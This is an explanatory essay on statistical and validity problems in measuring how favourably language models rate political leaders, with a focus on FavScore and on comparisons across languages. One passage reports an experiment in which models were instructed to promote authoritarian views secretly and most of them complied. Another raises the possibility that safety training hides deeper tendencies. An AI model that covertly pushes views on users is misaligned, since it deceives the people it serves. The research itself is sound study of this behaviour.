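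A permutation test shuffles labels that shouldn't matter if there is no real effect, and checks how often the shuffled data look as extreme as the real data. Piedrahita and colleagues used one to compare the two languages. According to their formula, it works like this:

1. Take every leader's English score and Mandarin score from one model.
2. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between all the English scores and all the Mandarin scores.
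3. For each leader, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the leader's two scores.
4. Calculate the distance again, and repeat the coin tosses 10,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the distance is at least as large as the real one.

These steps don't take a leader's regime into account. The formula tests whether the language affects the scores at all, so a model that rated every leader 0.2 higher in Mandarin would easily produce a positive result. According to the paper's text, however, the aim is to find out whether the distance between regimes differs between the languages.

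Gemini's result suggests that the code follows the text rather than the formula. Both groups gained about 0.2 in Mandarin, so the distance in step 2 must be about 0.2. After random swaps, each list would mix English and Mandarin scores, and the distances would almost always be far smaller. The formula should therefore give a p-value close to zero, but the paper reports 0.80. A p-value of 0.80 is reasonable for the question in the text, since Gemini's distance between regimes only went from 0.143 to 0.153. Claude's p-value of 0.25 also suggests that the code follows the text.

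The paper gives a p-value of 0.03 for Grok, which is too low for a rise of only 0.010 in its distance between regimes. Even if every leader's score had changed by exactly their group's average, random swaps would produce a change this large in about a tenth of the shuffles. The actual changes vary more from leader to leader, so the correct p-value should be higher still. The formula as written could produce 0.03 because Grok's scores rose a little overall. Anyone who wants to cite these p-values should first check which calculation the team's published code performs.

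### Testing the gap directly

Swapping scores is a poor way to test for a change in the gap, even if the code does it correctly. When a model rates everyone higher in Mandarin, each swap changes a leader's score a lot, and the shuffled gaps vary so much that the test may miss a real change.

A better method is to subtract each leader's English score from their Mandarin score and check whether this change differs between the two groups. Suppose a model rated eight leaders as follows.

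| Leader | Group | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | authoritarian | −0.30 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| 2 | authoritarian | −0.20 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| 3 | authoritarian | −0.10 | 0.15 | +0.25 |
| 4 | authoritarian | 0.00 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 5 | democratic | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 6 | democratic | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 7 | democratic | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 8 | democratic | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

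The authoritarian leaders gained 0.25 on average and the democratic leaders 0.10, so the gap shrank by 0.15. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight leaders "authoritarian". Only two of them, the real labelling and its reverse, give a difference in average gains of at least 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or 3%. If we instead swap the languages for individual leaders, 86 of the 256 possible combinations change the gap by at least 0.15, a p-value of 34%. The p-values differ because the general rise in ratings affects the second test but not the first.

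For the full list of leaders, an ordinary comparison of two averages will do. The standard error of the change in the gap is

√(*v*_D/88 + *v*_A/86),

where *v*_D and *v*_A are the variances of the individual changes among democratic and authoritarian leaders. The paper doesn't report them. If the changes had a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups, the standard error would be 0.023, and a change in the gap would have to exceed about 0.045 to be significant. The narrower gaps of GPT-4o, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Ministral would pass, and Claude's would just miss. The wider gaps of Gemini and Grok would be indistinguishable from no change at all, so it would be a mistake to treat these two models as exceptions that need an explanation.

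This test treats each leader as one observation. A model answered more than 6,700 questions about the two groups in each language, but its 39 answers about Putin all concern the same leader, so they don't count as 39 separate pieces of evidence about autocrats.

### Six leaders, thousands of times

Chang and colleagues did the opposite, asking about few leaders many times. Between 3 and 5 March 2025 they collected 5,000 responses from GPT-4o (which the article calls GPT-4o-mini in one place), 1,200 from DeepSeek, 3,000 from Grok and 10,000 from Mistral. The numbers differ because the researchers collected responses for a fixed time, and some companies' servers processed requests faster.

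Chang and colleagues asked 72 questions in a single prompt, 30 about countries and international organisations and 42 about leaders. The leaders were Xi Jinping, Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Emmanuel Macron. For each leader, the model gave an overall opinion from 1 ("very unfavorable") to 5 ("very favorable") and rated six aspects of their record, including the economy, human rights and the environment. Unlike in FavScore, all the answers were in one response, so the model could have rated one leader relative to the others. The model had to return only numbers, with no written reasoning.

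All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi favourably overall, although it put him slightly below neutral on human rights and rated Macron higher. *Statistical Tests for Figures* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in English, DeepSeek's overall opinion of Xi was 1.06 points higher than Mistral's, 1.38 higher than GPT-4o's and 1.64 higher than Grok's. One point on this scale corresponds to 0.5 on FavScore's, so these differences are larger than almost any in the FavScore averages. But such an effect on one leader would barely change FavScore's group averages, since a full extra point for Xi would raise the authoritarian average by only 0.012.

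The researchers also asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o the questions in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau). The table shows how much the overall opinion of a leader differed from its value in English.

| Leader | DeepSeek, simplified | DeepSeek, traditional | GPT-4o, simplified | GPT-4o, traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | +1.51 | +0.99 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
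| Joe Biden | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Donald Trump | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Vladimir Putin | −0.12 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

DeepSeek rated Xi much higher in Chinese, and higher in the simplified characters used in mainland China than in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. GPT-4o rated him slightly lower in both. A weaker Chinese word for "favourable" can't explain DeepSeek's results, because Biden's rating fell by a whole point while Xi's rose. The difference between the two scripts also suggests that a model's training texts affect its ratings, because a reader of one script would recognise the same words in the other. However, this comparison used only 554 DeepSeek responses, all from one questionnaire.

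To test whether models would rate anyone, the researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek more than 500 times about three fictional leaders, Elena Vostrikov, Jamal Okech and Matias del Sol, including whether they recognised them. GPT-4o correctly treated them as fictional 99.8% of the time, and DeepSeek always did. This is reassuring about the ratings of six very famous politicians, but it is weaker evidence about how models treat obscure real ones, especially in FavScore, which doesn't check whether a model knows the person.

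### Why 10,000 repetitions are not 10,000 pieces of evidence

Chang and colleagues compared the models using one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation between the models' averages by the variation within each model's answers. A large value of this ratio, *F*, means that the averages differ by more than chance would produce. They then used Tukey's test, which compares the models in pairs and corrects for the number of comparisons.

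Nearly every comparison was statistically significant. The overall results for Xi and Taiwan both have p-values below 0.001, although no two models differed by more than 0.06 points on Taiwan. Even the 0.03-point difference between DeepSeek and Mistral on Taiwan, equivalent to 0.015 on FavScore's scale, was significant, with a p-value of 0.043.

Such tests ask whether the difference would survive another run of the same prompt. With enough repetitions almost any difference does. The more interesting question is whether it would survive a new wording, and repetition can't answer that. Suppose a change of wording typically moves a model's average by *W*, and single answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of *R*. After *n* repetitions of one wording, the standard error of the average is

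√(*W*² + *R*²/*n*).

Suppose *R* = 0.5 and *W* = 0.1 points, and each of two models gives 10,000 responses to a single wording. Without *W*, the standard error of the difference between the models is 0.007, so a difference of 0.03 is more than four standard errors from zero. If the two models react independently to the wording, the correct standard error is 0.14, and the same difference is only about a fifth of a standard error from zero. Ten wordings with 100 repetitions each would give a far more precise comparison than one wording with 10,000.

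The study's data suggest that *R* is small. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature robustness checks*, ran DeepSeek 100 times at each of several temperatures, and none of its ratings varied by more than one point. They conclude that a few samples are enough for such audits. That's right for estimating the answer to one fixed prompt, and it means the last 9,900 of Mistral's 10,000 responses added very little.

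None of this threatens the main result about Xi, because a difference of more than a point is ten times the *W* in this example, and rewording the question would be unlikely to remove it. The small differences are less secure, and the statistical tables also contain errors. The analysis of variance implies 31,253 responses, but the article reports 19,200. For DeepSeek's three written languages, the appendix lists the same *F* of 401.21 for Russia, the United States, Taiwan and Trump, even though each one's average was the same in all three languages. Equal averages would make *F* zero, or undefined if the answers never varied. The article's statement that all language pairs differed significantly, except in one comparison for the United Nations, is therefore wrong for DeepSeek.

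### Do models keep their order in another language?

The ranking of models can also depend on the language of the questions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. They presented each statement four times in each language at a temperature of 0.5, then ranked the models on an economic axis and a social one. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and axis.

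A ranking drawn at random would reverse five of the ten pairs on average, so the English order was almost no help in predicting the order in the other languages. Some pairs were nearly tied in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were 0.06 units apart on the social axis, and their order could easily change from run to run. But several shifts were large. GPT-3.5 went from a clearly left-wing −5.65 on the economic axis in English to −0.87 in French.

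The FavScore averages show the same pattern. If we rank the eight models by how favourably they rate authoritarian leaders, 15 of the 28 pairs of models change order between English and Mandarin. If we rank them by the regime gap, 14 do. Ministral's average rating of authoritarian leaders was the lowest of all the models in English and the highest in Mandarin, so any claim about which model rates these leaders most favourably has to specify the language.

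Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tested whether translation caused the shifts. They replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with machine translations, and 12 of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few statements kept their direction and remained robust. Rewording the statements within each language affected the results more. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic position was 2.13 units further right in Spanish than in English, but with paraphrases it was practically the same in both languages. With a different political test, other models shifted. So the finding that language affects models' answers is robust, but the size and even the direction of a particular model's shift may not be. FavScore used only one Mandarin version, which Gemini 2.5 Flash translated and native speakers checked.

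### What has to stay the same

Psychologists face this problem whenever they give a questionnaire in two languages. They call the condition for a fair comparison measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both. A simple equation shows what this involves. Suppose that in language *L*

score = *a*_L + *b*_L × favourability,

where *a*_L is a general tendency to give high answers and *b*_L is how strongly the answers respond to favourability.

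- To compare the level of scores between languages, we need the same *a* and the same *b*.
- To compare regime gaps, we need only the same *b*, because *a* cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's.
- To compare the order of leaders, neither has to be the same, as long as *b* is positive.

The general rise in Mandarin is therefore the less reliable finding, since a milder word for "approve" is enough to change *a*. The narrower gap is more reliable but still uncertain, because a model that approves of nearly everyone in Mandarin, as Ministral may do, has a low *b*. All three comparisons also assume that the questions mean the same thing. If the Mandarin for "is willing to make hard decisions" sounds more like praise than the English does, that question will favour different leaders in each language, and no single *a* and *b* can describe the change.

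If Mandarin only changed how a model uses the scale, the model should rank the 196 leaders in about the same order in both languages, apart from chance differences. If authoritarian leaders ranked higher in Mandarin, the change would be hard to explain by the labels alone. Piedrahita and colleagues have the data to compare the rankings but don't report the comparison.

Other work suggests that both explanations are partly right. *Clash of Languages* (2026) estimated where the neutral point lies for 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models, but on most other topics the difference shrank or reversed. If the languages differed only in how strong the answer labels sound, every topic would have shifted in the same way. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026)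 compared how far models' answers favoured Russia in different languages. Across 35 countries, this measure correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably in Pew surveys. Differences in scale wording alone are unlikely to follow public opinion so closely.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of FavScore on current models. The closest substitute is a set of experiments in which researchers ask a model the same political question in English and Chinese, and a judge decides which answer reflects better on the leader, institution or country. The judge compares the two answers directly instead of using a rating scale, so the strength of a word like "approve" doesn't affect the result.

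Older models usually answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports that the answer in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a version with human judges, who preferred GPT-3.5's answer in Chinese 75.3% of the time when the question was about China. For questions about other countries, the result was no different from chance.

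That last result matters for interpreting FavScore. If asking in Chinese improves only what a model writes about China, that effect can't explain why Ministral or Gemini gave higher scores to nearly 200 leaders, only one of whom governs China. The general rise then looks more like a change in how models use the scale. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and others may behave differently.

*Model Audit* repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It uses 828 questions about six countries, and a panel of six models judges the answers, with translations that let them read both answers in one language. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* covers 37 other countries and finds that the less press freedom a country has, the more favourable models tend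 to be about it in its own language, compared with English. Both audits leave out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in *Cross-National Audit*.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a difference between languages should never be reported alone. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the comparisons, which looks close to even-handed. But its English answers were already very favourable, with phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", a slogan of the Chinese government. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other as well as with themselves. It treats every combination of model and language as a player in a tournament, and uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each player's strength from wins and losses:

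probability that *i* beats *j* = strength of *i* / (strength of *i* + strength of *j*).

The comparison puts 18 model-language pairs, from nine models and two languages, on one scale for each country. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds about 40 times those of the average model.

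## Checking the score against what models write and do

People usually ask a chatbot who a prime minister is, or for help with an essay or a speech, and rarely ask whether it strongly approves of the prime minister's healthcare policy. If FavScore matters for these users, a model that gives a leader a low score should also write less favourably about that leader when it is not asked for a rating.

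Psychologists call this a question of validity, which means whether a test measures what it should. Reliability is something else, namely whether repeating the test gives the same result. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Two kinds of validity matter here:

- Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree with each other.
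- Predictive validity means that a score forecasts behaviour outside the test, such as the tone of an essay.

A test can produce scores that fit theory but don't predict a model's behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports how models did on tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores were related to each other as theory predicts, but their correlations with the models' behaviour in other tasks were weak or negative. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* likewise concludes that questionnaire profiles are a poor guide to how models respond to realistic user requests.

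### Role models for 222 nationalities

The FavScore study contains a partial check of its own. Piedrahita and colleagues asked the same eight models to name role models for 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the names in three steps:

1. It decided whether the person was mainly known as a political figure, and when he or she was active.
2. It looked up V-Dem's regime type for the country in that period.
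3. It classified the person as democratic or authoritarian. For people in government this depended on how the government ruled, and for opponents and activists on their ideas.

Two volunteers reviewed 100 of these classifications, and each flagged four as wrong.

In English, 38% of the role models named were politicians, and 36% of those politicians were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the figures were 45% and 42%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers included Fidel Castro, and Gemini's included Bashar al-Assad.

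The change between languages supports FavScore. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, and seven of them also named a larger share of authoritarians among their political role models. The exception was Ministral-8B. Its ratings of authoritarian leaders rose by far the most, but the authoritarian share of its role models fell from 43% to 38%.

Comparing the models with each other gives no such support. If the tests measure the same attitude, models with a larger regime gap should name fewer authoritarian role models and score lower on the F-scale, so both correlations should be negative. In English, the regime gap's correlation with the share of authoritarian role models is close to zero (0.06), and its correlation with the F-scale is positive (0.46).

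This is weak evidence against FavScore because it comes from only eight models. The 95% intervals run from about −0.68 to 0.73 for the first correlation and from −0.36 to 0.88 for the second. The eight models also barely differ on role models in English, where seven have an authoritarian share between 33% and 37%.

Answers to the role-model task reflect a country's history and the model's interpretation of "role model", as well as favourability towards current leaders. A country with a long history of dictatorship has few democratic politicians to choose from, and for countries under authoritarian rule, 67% of the politicians named were authoritarian. Models also seem to treat "role model" as partly meaning "important person". In the rewording test with 20 countries, asking DeepSeek V3 in English for famous people raised the authoritarian share from 33% to 69%, while adding a definition of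 a positive role model lowered it to 19%. The same definition made little difference for Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin, where the share went from 64% to 67%.

### Asking for a description first

A more direct check is to let a model write about a politician and rate the text afterwards. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, did this with 19 models and 3,991 people of political relevance, in up to six languages. Their method has two stages:

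1. The model gets a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with no hint that anyone will look for an opinion.
2. In a new conversation, the same model reads the description as the work of an unnamed writer. It says what that writer probably thinks of the person, on five points from "very negative" to "very positive".

The researchers arrived at this design by trial and error. When they asked models to evaluate a person morally, many refused. Moving the rating to a new conversation reduced refusals considerably.

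American models writing in English were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. On Chang and colleagues' survey questions, DeepSeek likewise rated Xi Jinping higher than Western models did. This agreement between two very different methods is good evidence of convergent validity for large effects.

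A weakness of the second stage is that each model rates its own text. If two models write equally warm descriptions but one rates its text "neutral" and the other "positive", their scores differ by half a point on a scale from −1 to +1. Having one panel of models rate all the texts would remove this difference.

Rozado had 20 chatbots each write 15 texts about each of 290 public figures, mostly Western leaders and American politicians, judges and journalists. The prompts were neutral, such as a request for the most important facts about the person. A single outside rater, GPT-4o-mini, then rated each text as negative, neutral or positive. The chatbots generally wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones.

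Rozado's three other methods also placed the chatbots left of centre. The results differed for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Political orientation tests put these models near the centre, while the methods based on free text found a mild lean to the left. Rozado suspects that the tests missed this lean because base models often answer incoherently, and random answers average out near the middle.

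One of these methods counts phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. When Rozado applied it to a million news articles, the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' political slant. FavScore has no comparable test on cases where the right answer is known.

Nobody seems to have compared FavScores with free descriptions of the same leaders, although doing so would not be expensive. One description and one rating for each of 196 leaders, from eight models in two languages, would take 6,272 requests. Ten descriptions per leader, each with its own rating, would take 62,720, about half as many as the original study used.

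The comparison would also give a much more precise estimate than a correlation across eight models, because each model provides 196 pairs of scores. With 196 pairs, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.42, compared with −0.51 to 0.83 for eight pairs.

Chance errors limit how high such a correlation can get. If two measures reflect exactly the same thing, the expected correlation between them is

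√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

where reliability is the share of the variance between leaders that doesn't come from chance. For FavScore this is the *w* from the shrinkage formula, which was 0.81 in the example with 39 answers. If a single rated description had a reliability of 0.5, the highest correlation to expect would be 0.64. Averaging ten descriptions would raise that limit to about 0.86. Researchers should therefore calculate this limit before they call a correlation of 0.5 disappointing.

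### Four ways to measure authoritarian answers

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, compared questionnaires with more realistic tasks. They tested 17 models in English with four approaches:

- In closed questionnaires, a model chose how far it agreed with statements from 15 published surveys on authoritarian attitudes.
- In open answers, it responded to the same statements in its own words, and three other models judged whether it agreed.
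- In behavioural tasks, it read one of 120 described situations and picked one of five actions.
- In realistic requests, it carried out 1,000 writing tasks, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. Another model judged whether the text endorsed authoritarian views.

The share of authoritarian responses was commonly about 20% to 50% in the closed questionnaires, but only about 1% to 8% in the realistic requests. Several differences between the tasks help explain this gap.

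In the closed format, a model that picked its answers at random would give an authoritarian response 44.7% of the time, so confused or inconsistent answers push the rate up towards that level. Confusion doesn't raise the rate in essays in the same way, because a muddled essay about Saudi Arabia rarely praises authoritarian rule by accident.

The two formats also measure different things. In a questionnaire, mild agreement with a statement about traditional values adds as much to the rate as strong agreement with harsh punishment. In an essay, the judge checks for authoritarian views that the text expresses without enough criticism. Many writing tasks offer little opportunity to express such views, but this can't be the main reason the rates differ, because the rates in writing didn't rise consistently when the researchers looked only at riskier topics.

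Another explanation is that developers train models to avoid authoritarian statements in ordinary prose. The researchers could check this only for Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. Its base version already had a low rate of such statements when given realistic requests, so later training can explain little of the difference for this model.

The judges make mistakes too. In the open answers, they recognised only 38% of the authoritarian responses and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

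true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

With a detection rate of 38% and a false alarm rate of 3%, judges who flag 10% of a model's answers give a corrected rate of (0.10 − 0.03)/(0.38 − 0.03) = 20%. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the corrected rate would be 15%. Free text is more realistic, but scoring it adds errors that a closed question avoids.

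The closed questionnaires may still be valid, because one test can give much higher numbers than another and still put the models in the same order. Einwiller and colleagues therefore calculated how well each approach's results correlated with those from the realistic requests across 14 models.

| Approach | Correlation with realistic requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaires | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
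| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The closed questionnaires did not predict which models would write authoritarian texts. Open answers to the same statements predicted this much better, so the format seems to matter more than the content. But the intervals overlap widely, and the data are still compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 for the closed questionnaires. Most of the variation in the realistic requests probably comes from the few models with unusually high rates.

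FavScore is between the closed and open formats, because a model writes out its reasoning before it picks an option. Piedrahita and colleagues could ask a panel of models to rate this reasoning without seeing the chosen option, and then compare the panel's ratings with the options chosen. That would require no new answers about any leader.

Einwiller and colleagues also object that ratings of leaders show a model's associations with political figures, not whether its texts are authoritarian. That is true, but a low correlation between FavScore and authoritarian essays would not make FavScore invalid. FavScore is meant to measure how favourably a model rates leaders, so it should be compared with texts about leaders.

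### A questionnaire and a ballot

Even two sets of political questions can give different results for the same models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament on the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler also asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss national referendums after reading a short official summary of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost all of them, which left eight models.

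Barmettler calculated how often each model agreed with each of six parties, then correlated this agreement with the parties' positions from left to right. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from left to right. The correlation was higher on the referendums than on the questionnaire for all eight models, rising on average from −0.77 to +0.34. On the referendums, most models agreed most often with centrist parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower.

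A tendency to vote against change could explain much of this. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting yes on new proposals, so a model that often votes no will look less left-wing. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A habit of voting no can therefore look like a political position, just as a habit of saying yes would look like favourability in FavScore.

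Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its direction on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.55. The models also gave such similar answers on Smartvote that there was little variation to predict from. The reversal of the left–right pattern is much stronger evidence that the choice of test matters.

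The referendum questions still differ greatly from ordinary use. The models answered with a single word and without written reasoning, so this was another closed questionnaire, though with more concrete questions. A comparable experiment for FavScore would replace "how Emmanuel Macron is handling social security" with a specific reform and ask whether that reform was right.

### The same post under three names

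Free descriptions mix a model's attitude to a leader with the facts about that leader. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* avoids this by changing only the name attached to a text. The researchers took 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders: the centre-left prime minister Pedro Sánchez, the centre-right Alberto Núñez Feijóo and the radical-right Santiago Abascal. They removed the names of leaders and parties from the posts, then showed models each post without an author and under each of the three leaders' names.

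The model, gpt-oss-20b, played 791 invented readers with different values. Each reader supported a post (+1), stayed neutral (0) or rejected it (−1). A separate question placed the readers on the left, in the centre or on the right. The table shows how much each name changed the average reaction compared with the same posts without a named author.

| Name shown | All readers | Left | Centre | Right |
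|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Feijóo | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Abascal | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Every name lowered support, and Abascal's lowered it almost twice as much as the others. The averages for Sánchez and Feijóo were equal, but left-wing and right-wing readers reacted to the two names in opposite ways.

When shown without an author's name, Sánchez's posts averaged 0.47 and Abascal's −0.35. The 0.82 difference is far larger than the effect of any name. If the researchers had only compared reactions to each leader's own posts, they would have mistaken most of this difference for an attitude towards the leader.

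The experiment covers one fairly small model, and the answers reflect the characters it was playing. The penalties were also largest for implausible combinations, such as a post defending the government under the name of an opposition leader. Still, the design would work well for testing FavScore. Researchers could show a model the same policy proposal under the names of 20 heads of government, without giving it a character to play. If FavScore has predictive validity, proposals should do worse under the names of leaders with low scores.

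### Instructions that users don't see

Companies that build a product on a language model usually give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user writes anything. The published FavScore template has no system prompt, so its results describe the model in a form that many users never encounter.

In a side experiment with Grok 4, system prompts raised the model's average F-scale score from 1.97 to as much as 5.00. Even a prompt to play an "unhinged comedian" raised it to 3.33. The largest increase was more than three times the 0.90 difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight main models in English. Piedrahita and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with FavScore.

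The result also supports the F-scale, since a model instructed to be authoritarian scored high on it, as it should. The same test would be easy to run on FavScore by instructing a model, in the system prompt, to admire or despise a particular leader.

Einwiller and colleagues instructed 17 models to promote authoritarian views secretly. All but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 then gave more authoritarian open-ended answers to survey statements, and also wrote authoritarian texts much more often in response to realistic requests. A large, deliberate change in a model thus shows up in both its survey answers and the texts it writes, though small differences between ordinary models may not.

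### Hidden tendencies or forced answers?

With closed questions, every leader gets the same 39 questions, so one can't score lower than another just because the text about them covers a war and the other's covers tourism. A script can read the answers without a second model that makes its own mistakes, and other researchers can repeat the whole procedure.

Closed questions might also reveal tendencies that don't show in a model's essays. Einwiller and colleagues argue that safety training could make a model's prose harmless on the surface while leaving deeper tendencies in place. These might matter when the user wants something other than prose, such as when a model has to choose which of two politicians' statements to put at the top of a news summary.

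The opposing view is that the tendency exists only in the test. Buyl and colleagues point out that models' answers to direct questions change with the wording, and that ordinary users rarely ask such questions. A model that would normally give a balanced account has to choose "approve" or "disapprove", and whatever decides that choice may not affect anything else it writes.

If closed questions reveal a real tendency, it should also appear in some other task where the model has to favour one leader over another. If FavScores don't predict how a model describes leaders, chooses between them or reacts to their names, the forced format is a simpler explanation for the scores than a hidden tendency. The evidence so far suggests that large differences between models, such as the gap between DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's ratings of Xi, also appear in free text. There is little reason to expect the same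 of differences of a few hundredths.

### What would an unbiased score be?

Even a valid score wouldn't show whether a model is biased, because bias depends on what the score should have been. The table compares three possible standards for what it should be.

| Standard | Regime gap of an unbiased model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all leaders | zero | It ignores what leaders have done |
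| Agreement with human polls | depends on whose opinions count | Publics disagree, and some can't speak freely |
| Agreement with expert assessments | probably above zero | Experts on democracy don't rate likeability or healthcare |

How to judge the FavScore study's best-known finding depends on whether all leaders should get equal scores. If they should, all 16 regime gaps in the study are biases in favour of democratic leaders, six of the eight models are less biased in Mandarin, and Ministral-8B's Mandarin gap of 0.04 is the best result. If a gap should exist because experts judge democracies to be better governed, the smaller gaps in Mandarin look like a move in the wrong direction.

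It is hard to argue that leaders should score equally on all 39 questions, because an economic forecast for Norway should differ from one for a country at war. Rozado recommends that chatbots be accurate about facts and avoid taking sides on "lawful normative issues". Under this rule, a chatbot could give different forecasts for different leaders, but should show no preference on questions such as whether a leader is a person to admire. Limiting the rule to "lawful" issues is a problem outside democracies, where a ruler may have made it legal to jail opponents.

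To compare the score with human polls, researchers first have to choose which public to use. In Spain's official polls, left-wing respondents gave Sánchez 6.2 out of 10 on average and right-wing respondents 2.3. Opinions also change. Right-wing respondents preferred Feijóo to Abascal in every monthly poll from April 2022 to December 2024, but rated Abascal higher in 16 of the 20 polls since then. The readers that gpt-oss-20b simulated still preferred Feijóo, which fits the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2024 but not most of the recent polls.

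No poll covers all 196 leaders, and approval ratings in a dictatorship may reflect fear or censorship. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, whose latest round covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The survey is a good basis for comparing general values, but it doesn't show how favourable a model should be to a particular prime minister. A model can also do well on one measure of how close its answers are to people's and badly on another, since Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common measures.

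Expert assessments avoid some of these problems. V-Dem's ratings cover most countries, including those where honest polling is difficult. But they concern elections, courts and civil rights, which FavScore's questions leave out, so we can't use them to judge how large the gap should be on the economy or on a leader's honesty. Other expert data, such as health or employment statistics, would cover some of the questions. We could also use them to check whether part of the gap comes from wealth, since many democracies are richer than most autocracies.

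Buyl and colleagues reject the search for a neutral point because they think each culture and ideology defines neutrality for itself. They describe how models differ without calling any of them biased. This avoids a difficult argument, but a newspaper or school choosing a chatbot still needs some standard.

Consistency across languages is a more modest requirement, because researchers can test it without deciding how favourable the ratings ought to be. A leader's record is the same in English and Mandarin, so a fair model should arguably give the same score in both. Ministral fails this test, since it rated authoritarian leaders 0.48 higher in Mandarin than in English. But someone who wants models to match public opinion could object to the test, because Mandarin speakers may see these leaders differently from English speakers. Researchers should therefore state their standard before they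 collect the scores, when they can't yet know which models it will favour.
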